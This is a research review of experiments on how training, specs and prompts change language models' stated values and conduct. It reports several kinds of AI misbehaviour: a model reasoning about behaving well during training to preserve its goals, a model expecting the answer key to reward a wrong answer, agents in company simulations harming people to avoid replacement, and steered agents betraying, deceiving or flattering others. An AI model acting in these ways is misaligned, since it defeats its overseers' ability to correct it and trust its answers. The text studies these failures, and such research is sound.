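Researchers who use a checkpoint panel assume that the model answers a question the same way whether or not it expects the answer to affect its training. Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research give a reason to doubt this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They noticed that during standard tests, which did not mention training, GLM-5.3 sometimes considered in its written reasoning how training on its actions would affect future models. For instance, it reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely later.

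GLM-5.3 was protecting the goals it thought its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training, and so keep those goals from changing.

*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a related case from Claude Fable 5.2's training. The model knew that the published answer to a question was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway, and reasoned that training would penalise the honest answer by comparison. An answer given in such a situation may reflect what the model expects training to reward more than what it would say elsewhere.

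Reinforcement learning complicates the distinction between selection and influence. The model learns from its own behaviour, so that behaviour influences its later values. If the model chooses its behaviour with those later values in mind, its present values help determine what it will learn, much as a nurse's values help determine which ward she works on, which in turn influences her values.

So far the reasoning seems to be rare. Apollo Research, quoted by thezvi in *Misaligned!*, reported it in about one or two of every thousand test runs. If it reversed the stance of two answers in a thousand, an average probability in *Value Drifts* would move by at most 0.002, far less than the 0.38 shift that fine-tuning produced. The rate could be higher for questions about values, though, and reading a model's reasoning reveals only what the model writes down.

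A rate that rises during training would be a bigger problem, because later checkpoints would answer differently even if their values had stayed the same. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has seen such reasoning become more elaborate during one kind of reinforcement learning. By the end, its researchers struggled in some scenarios to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

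Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the final model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a pilot project that will let Apollo's staff question intermediate checkpoints at OpenAI, though only for agreed models and periods. With such access, researchers could ask each checkpoint the same questions twice, once saying that the answers will be used for training and once saying that they won't. If the gap between the two sets of answers grew from one checkpoint to the next, part of the apparent drift in values would be a change in how the model responds to being trained.

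## Changing a model's values and measuring what it does

Asking every checkpoint the same questions shows when a model's stated values changed. To learn whether values influence behaviour, a researcher has to change the values on purpose and see what else changes. This takes five steps.

1. Make several copies of one model.
2. Put the value into the training data or the prompt of some copies, and change nothing else.
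3. Give the other copies a control text of equal length that leaves the value out. Almost any extra training changes a model a little, and so can a longer prompt.
4. Ask every copy about the value, with questions that were not in the training data.
5. Observe what every copy does, on tasks unlike the training.

The last step guards against a model that has only learned to pass the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling one of its safety tests, the model almost never acted harmfully in that kind of test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

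### The same examples with different reasons

Some developers write a document, called a Model Spec or constitution, that sets out how their models should behave. They usually teach it through examples of good behaviour, but the same examples can fit several values, which creates an identification problem. A model that learns to choose cream cheese over Brie may have learned to prefer affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese.

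Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether explanations could determine which value a model learns. They wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses, one because the cheeses are affordable and the other because they fit pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on generated documents discussing the first spec, and another copy on documents discussing the second. They call this midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

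After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This pattern held on average over four training runs. The fine-tuning was identical, so the documents must explain the difference. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less, so the conversations strengthened each value without specifying it.

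These results concern preferences and opinions, which are closer to stated values than to conduct. Li and colleagues also tested how models act. They wrote a spec explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good goal doesn't justify harmful means. They trained models on documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations with one question and one answer. In the tests, each model worked as an agent inside a company, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by harmful means.

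| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The advantage over the comparison method is very large for the first model and moderate for the second. It also depends on the amount of fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With 80,000 examples, the comparison method caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. For that model, the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of about ten.

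#### Explaining values or adding rules

The comparison models were not trained on the 41 million tokens of documents, so the comparison does not show whether the values in the documents mattered or whether any long text about well-behaved AI would have had the same effect.

An experiment by Li and colleagues deals with this better. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added enough subrules to make it as long as the version with explanations. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

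Adding detail to the bare rules reduced harmful actions, whether the detail was subrules or explanations of values. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing one kind of failure, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%, which leaves little room for a difference. The evidence that explaining values works better than adding subrules therefore comes mostly from one kind of failure in one model.

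### Demonstrations and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared two ways of training a model, showing it what to do and showing it why. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI system had a chance to reach its goal unethically and didn't take it. The situations were very similar to those in the tests, but the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%.

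The researchers then produced new transcripts of the same kind, but with temporary instructions that encouraged the model to think about its obligations while it wrote. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI system behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the second set brought harmful actions down to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to the same number of transcripts.

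Both sets contained the right action, so copying it can't explain the difference. The reasons might explain it, but the temporary instructions also encouraged openness and deference to human decisions, which may have improved the new answers in other ways.

A third dataset resembled the tests less than the earlier data did. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice rather than acting itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%. Both versions had the same format, so practice at giving advice was not enough to produce the lower rate.

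The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The rate of harmful behaviour in one test fell from 65% to 19% with a large, carefully built set of these texts, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

### Training only what a model says

The transcripts and advice mix statements about values with examples of good conduct. Two other studies trained models almost entirely on such statements and then tested them on other tasks.

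Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote a questionnaire of 594 descriptions of Schwartz's ten values and had three small models rate each one from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a copy to rate that value's descriptions 1 and keep its other ratings the same. They trained a control copy on the same questions with all the original ratings, so the two copies' training data differed only in the ratings of one value.

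To test whether the change went beyond the questionnaire, they used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One person had refused to lend a struggling friend a large sum because of the financial risk. A model that cares less about security should be more inclined to blame the person who refused. The researchers scored each shift as

gain = change in probability of the expected verdict − change in probability of the opposite verdict + ½ × change in probability of the remaining verdict.

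If 9 percentage points move from the opposite verdict to the expected one, the gain is 18.

| | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in ratings of the chosen value (points) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Average change in ratings of other values (points) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average gain in moral judgements | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Gain for conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Gain for conformity after rewording | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.0 |

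The ratings changed about equally in all three models, but the judgements changed far more in Qwen than in Falcon. For conformity, the ratings fell without a corresponding change in the judgements.

Nie and colleagues noticed that most of their descriptions of conformity were about restraint and following rules, so they had GPT-4o rewrite them in more active terms. The gains for conformity then became positive, though small. Rewriting the descriptions of self-direction, benevolence and universalism in less active terms reduced the gains in all three models. For universalism in Qwen, the gain fell from +14.6 to −11.8.

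A reversal that large is hard to explain if training changed the verdicts only by lowering one underlying value. The wording seems to have had a separate effect. The verdicts are also judgements about other people, so they don't directly measure the model's own conduct.

Text-based games gave a measure closer to behavior. In all three models, copies trained to rate achievement low scored fewer points, while training copies to rate power low had no consistent effect. The games reward players for achievements and points, so the lower scores closely match a lower value on achievement. General tests of knowledge and mathematics showed no severe loss of ability.

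#### Reactions to a late bus

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied beliefs about oneself. These are not values in Schwartz's sense, but their design suits the question well. They trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Every version of the data used the same situations, and each expressed one belief, such as being incapable or being capable.

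In behaviour tests on three of these models, the "incapable" copies answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often. They knew about as much as the other copies, since both kinds answered about the same number of questions correctly when that option was removed. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" copies chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. The training data contained no factual questions, so this is good evidence that training a model's statements can change what it does elsewhere.

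Wu and colleagues measured 17 behaviours, and only two of their predictions held in every set of models they tested. One behaviour changed in the opposite direction to their prediction, and several others depended only on whether the belief was negative or positive.

### Side effects of adding a value

Training a model towards one value can change its other values, as value-change exercises do in people. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, examined this for 15 values, including honesty, creativity and deception. They used preference optimization on pairs of answers, always marking as better the only one that expressed the value. They also tried asking for the value in the prompt, both alone and combined with the training.

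The table shows how often answers to questions about political topics expressed the chosen value, averaged over all 15.

| | No change | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, pretrained only | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral, finished model | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the finished model, the prompt accounted for nearly all of the effect, so training does not necessarily change a model more deeply than prompting does. The same language model picked the training examples and scored the results, so if it mistook some other feature for a value, it would select examples with that feature and then score the feature as success. Human annotators confirmed only 38% of its empathy labels.

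Related values tended to appear together. Training for creativity also produced more talk of innovation, and training for justice produced more talk of fairness. Training for honesty, empathy or respect for the law made models refuse more harmful requests. Training for creativity lowered refusals, even more than training for deception or violence did.

Training for any of the 15 values made the models more validating and more empathetic in tone. Arora and colleagues conclude that even desirable values can make a model more sycophantic. But the values may not be responsible, since training for violence had the same side effect as training for honesty. The study compared the trained models with the originals, so the extra training itself or the kind of answers in the preference data could have produced the warmer tone. Training copies on similar preference pairs without a chosen value would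 show how much of the change happens anyway.

### Values in the prompt

A prompt doesn't change the model, so any difference in behaviour comes from the text the model reads. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, used prompts to study agents that repeatedly improve a program. They wrote four statements of 133 to 137 words, one for each of Schwartz's broad groups of values, and put one in the file that the agent read at the start of every session. The two controls were a 132-word passage about pleasures such as birdsong and rain, and a single sentence stating that the agent had no values.

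The agents worked on six tasks, with ten runs of 15 sessions for each statement. Across all tasks, a run with openness to change had about a 79% chance of outscoring a run with conservation, and the no-values control scored between the two. The passage about birdsong made no significant difference overall, so the length of the text can't explain the results.

The programs also differed. In a programming contest problem about drawing a boundary around one kind of fish while leaving out another, every conservation run kept a method that divides the area into columns, while every openness run switched to a more flexible one. The influence was smaller where agents had less freedom. In a sliding-tile game, the gap between the best and worst average scores shrank from 1.81 to 0.70 standard deviations when the researchers fixed the main search program and let agents adjust only its settings.

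Liang and colleagues also reworded two of the statements for the contest problem, expressing each as rules, outcomes to weigh, or character traits. In a separate test, they let the agents revise their own statements.

| Version of the statement | Openness, average score | Conservation, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 571,927 | 511,544 |
| As rules | 559,659 | 478,644 |
| As outcomes | 561,063 | 524,396 |
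| As character | 566,676 | 519,751 |
| Agent may revise it | 557,242 | 536,851 |

The control with no values scored 550,220. Openness did significantly worse when reworded as rules or as outcomes than in its original form, while none of the three rewordings of conservation made a significant difference. Every rewording was 32 to 42 words longer than the original, so length may explain the drop for openness. When agents could revise their statements, openness did significantly worse and conservation significantly better than with fixed statements, and the gap between the two values fell by two thirds.

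These statements may not have given the agents values at all. The instructions in the file were to choose the change that best advanced their values, and the openness statement recommended a "bold transformation" over a "safe incremental tweak". An agent that rewrote its program was following advice about how to work, and a person can follow such advice from an employer without coming to value novelty.

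#### A community of agents

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether their prompts changed agents' stated values before they looked at behaviour. They steered agents towards or away from each of Schwartz's values and gave them a value questionnaire. Then they put 25 agents in a simulated community where each had to earn resources every day to survive. The agents could work, talk, give things away or attack each other.

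When prompts steered every agent away from benevolence, the population collapsed quickly. The community's survival fell steeply even when only about a quarter of the agents had this prompt. Steering agents towards power led to more betrayal and deception, and steering them away from it led to less. Both prompts were about power, so extra text alone can't explain the opposite results.

Less intuitively, benevolence also increased sycophancy, and the population did better when agents cared less about tradition, even though tradition was associated with more cooperation. Another language model identified these behaviours in the agents' records, and it may share some of the agents' biases. Zhang and colleagues also note that prompts have temporary effects and may alter several values at once. The simulation made cooperation unusually important for survival, so the collapse is not a forecast for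 AI agents in general.

### Predicting which other values will change

If training a model on one value affects others, it would help to know which ones before training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For each of 49 of these values, they trained a separate copy of each of four models. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using situations where two values conflict.

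Suppose a model acts in line with a value in a share *a* of situations before training and *a′* afterwards. The researchers scored the change as

(*a′* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) if it rose, or (*a′* − *a*) ÷ *a* if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap and scores 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to zero scores −1.

They then tried to predict these scores from how similar two values are. One method compared the written definitions of the values. Others used the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each value, they took the average activations for answers that supported it and subtracted the average for answers that opposed it. Two values counted as similar if their differences pointed in a similar direction.

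Similarity between definitions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effects of training. The best methods using activations reached 0.45, and the ceiling is about 0.89 for any measure that assumes two values affect each other equally. Liu and colleagues had removed near-duplicates from their list, which probably hurt the comparison of definitions, since it should work best on values with almost the same meaning. Still, comparing sample answers, which show how a model applies a value, worked much better than comparing definitions, even with the same text-comparison software.

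The researchers also trained 64 copies of one model on different sets of six values, then inserted a message into the conversation that went against those values. Copies trained on sets of values with more similar activations were more likely to keep to their values afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' definitions did not significantly predict this.

### Whether a model's explanation names the cause

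All of these experiments show that a model's training or prompt influences its behaviour. If a model trained on honesty behaves honestly and says it does so because it values honesty, the experiments do not establish that this explanation is right.

When asked why it prefers cream cheese to Brie, the copy that learned to like cheap cheese may answer that cream cheese is more affordable. But its training documents included that explanation, so it could repeat it even if something else determined its choices. A better test would offer it a cream cheese that costs more than the Brie. If it still picked the cream cheese, affordability would not explain that choice. Its preference for affordable art and transport is better evidence that it values affordability than its explanation is.

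A correlation between good answers and good conduct has the same weakness. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that gave better answers to open questions about the constitution also acted harmfully less often. These models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents about the constitution, so the documents could have improved the answers and the conduct separately.

A model's answers can also depend on how the question refers to it. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "you" think and what "Claude" thinks, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. It is unclear which answer should explain the model's behavior.

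Wu and colleagues found that their models' ratings on standard self-report scales showed whether a trained belief was negative or positive, but did not distinguish a belief in being incapable from a belief in being unlovable or worthless. The models' judgements of other people also changed about as much as their judgements of themselves. A generic-subject control would probably have shown little in those answers that was specific to the model, even though training had changed its behaviour.

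### A two-by-two design

Researchers could separate these possibilities by training statements and behaviour independently and measuring both in every copy of the model. Suppose the value is honesty. The statement data contain answers about how important honesty is, with no examples of honest conduct. The behaviour data show agents reporting bad results accurately, with no mention of values. Each dataset also has a neutral version, equally long and similar in style, that has nothing to do with honesty. Combining the honesty or neutral version of each dataset gives four kinds of copy, shown here with invented results.

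| Copy | Statement data | Behaviour data | Ranks honesty first | Reports bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | Neutral | 60% | 50% |
| B | Honesty | Neutral | 90% | 54% |
| C | Neutral | Honesty | 63% | 80% |
| D | Honesty | Honesty | 92% | 90% |

Trained statements change behaviour by 4 percentage points (B compared with A), and trained behaviour changes statements by 3 points (C compared with A). If these effects just added up, D would report bad results 84% of the time. Its actual rate is 6 points higher because the two kinds of training were combined, much as documents and fine-tuning worked best together in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

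In this example, B shows that changing the statements alone has very little effect on honest reporting. A developer who always trained statements and behaviour together would miss this, because they would have only A and D to compare. They would see stated honesty rise by 32 points and honest reporting by 40, and might conclude that the first had caused the second.

Kutasov and colleagues came close to this design. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model that had already trained on documents about the constitution. One copy was given general fine-tuning (roughly A), one was fine-tuned on questions about its values (roughly B), and one was fine-tuned on harmless behaviour (roughly C). A fourth copy, fine-tuned on both harmless behaviour and questions about its values, would complete the design. However, the examples of harmless behaviour may well have included statements about values,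 and the design needs to keep the two separate.

The researchers could then ask each copy why it reports bad results. If C's answer is that it values honesty, its training on behaviour may have given it a value that the questions did not detect, or the answer may be merely plausible. To find out, they could train C further to rate honesty low, as Nie and colleagues did with other values. If C still reported bad results 80% of the time, the stated value would not be sustaining its behaviour. They would have to measure behaviour again after each round of training, since even training a model on its own behavioural record can change how it behaves.

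Detecting small effects would take many copies. If honest reporting has a standard deviation of 5 points across copies with the same training, researchers would need about 25 copies of A and 25 of B to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference. With four copies of each, as in the main experiments by Li and colleagues, they would usually miss it.
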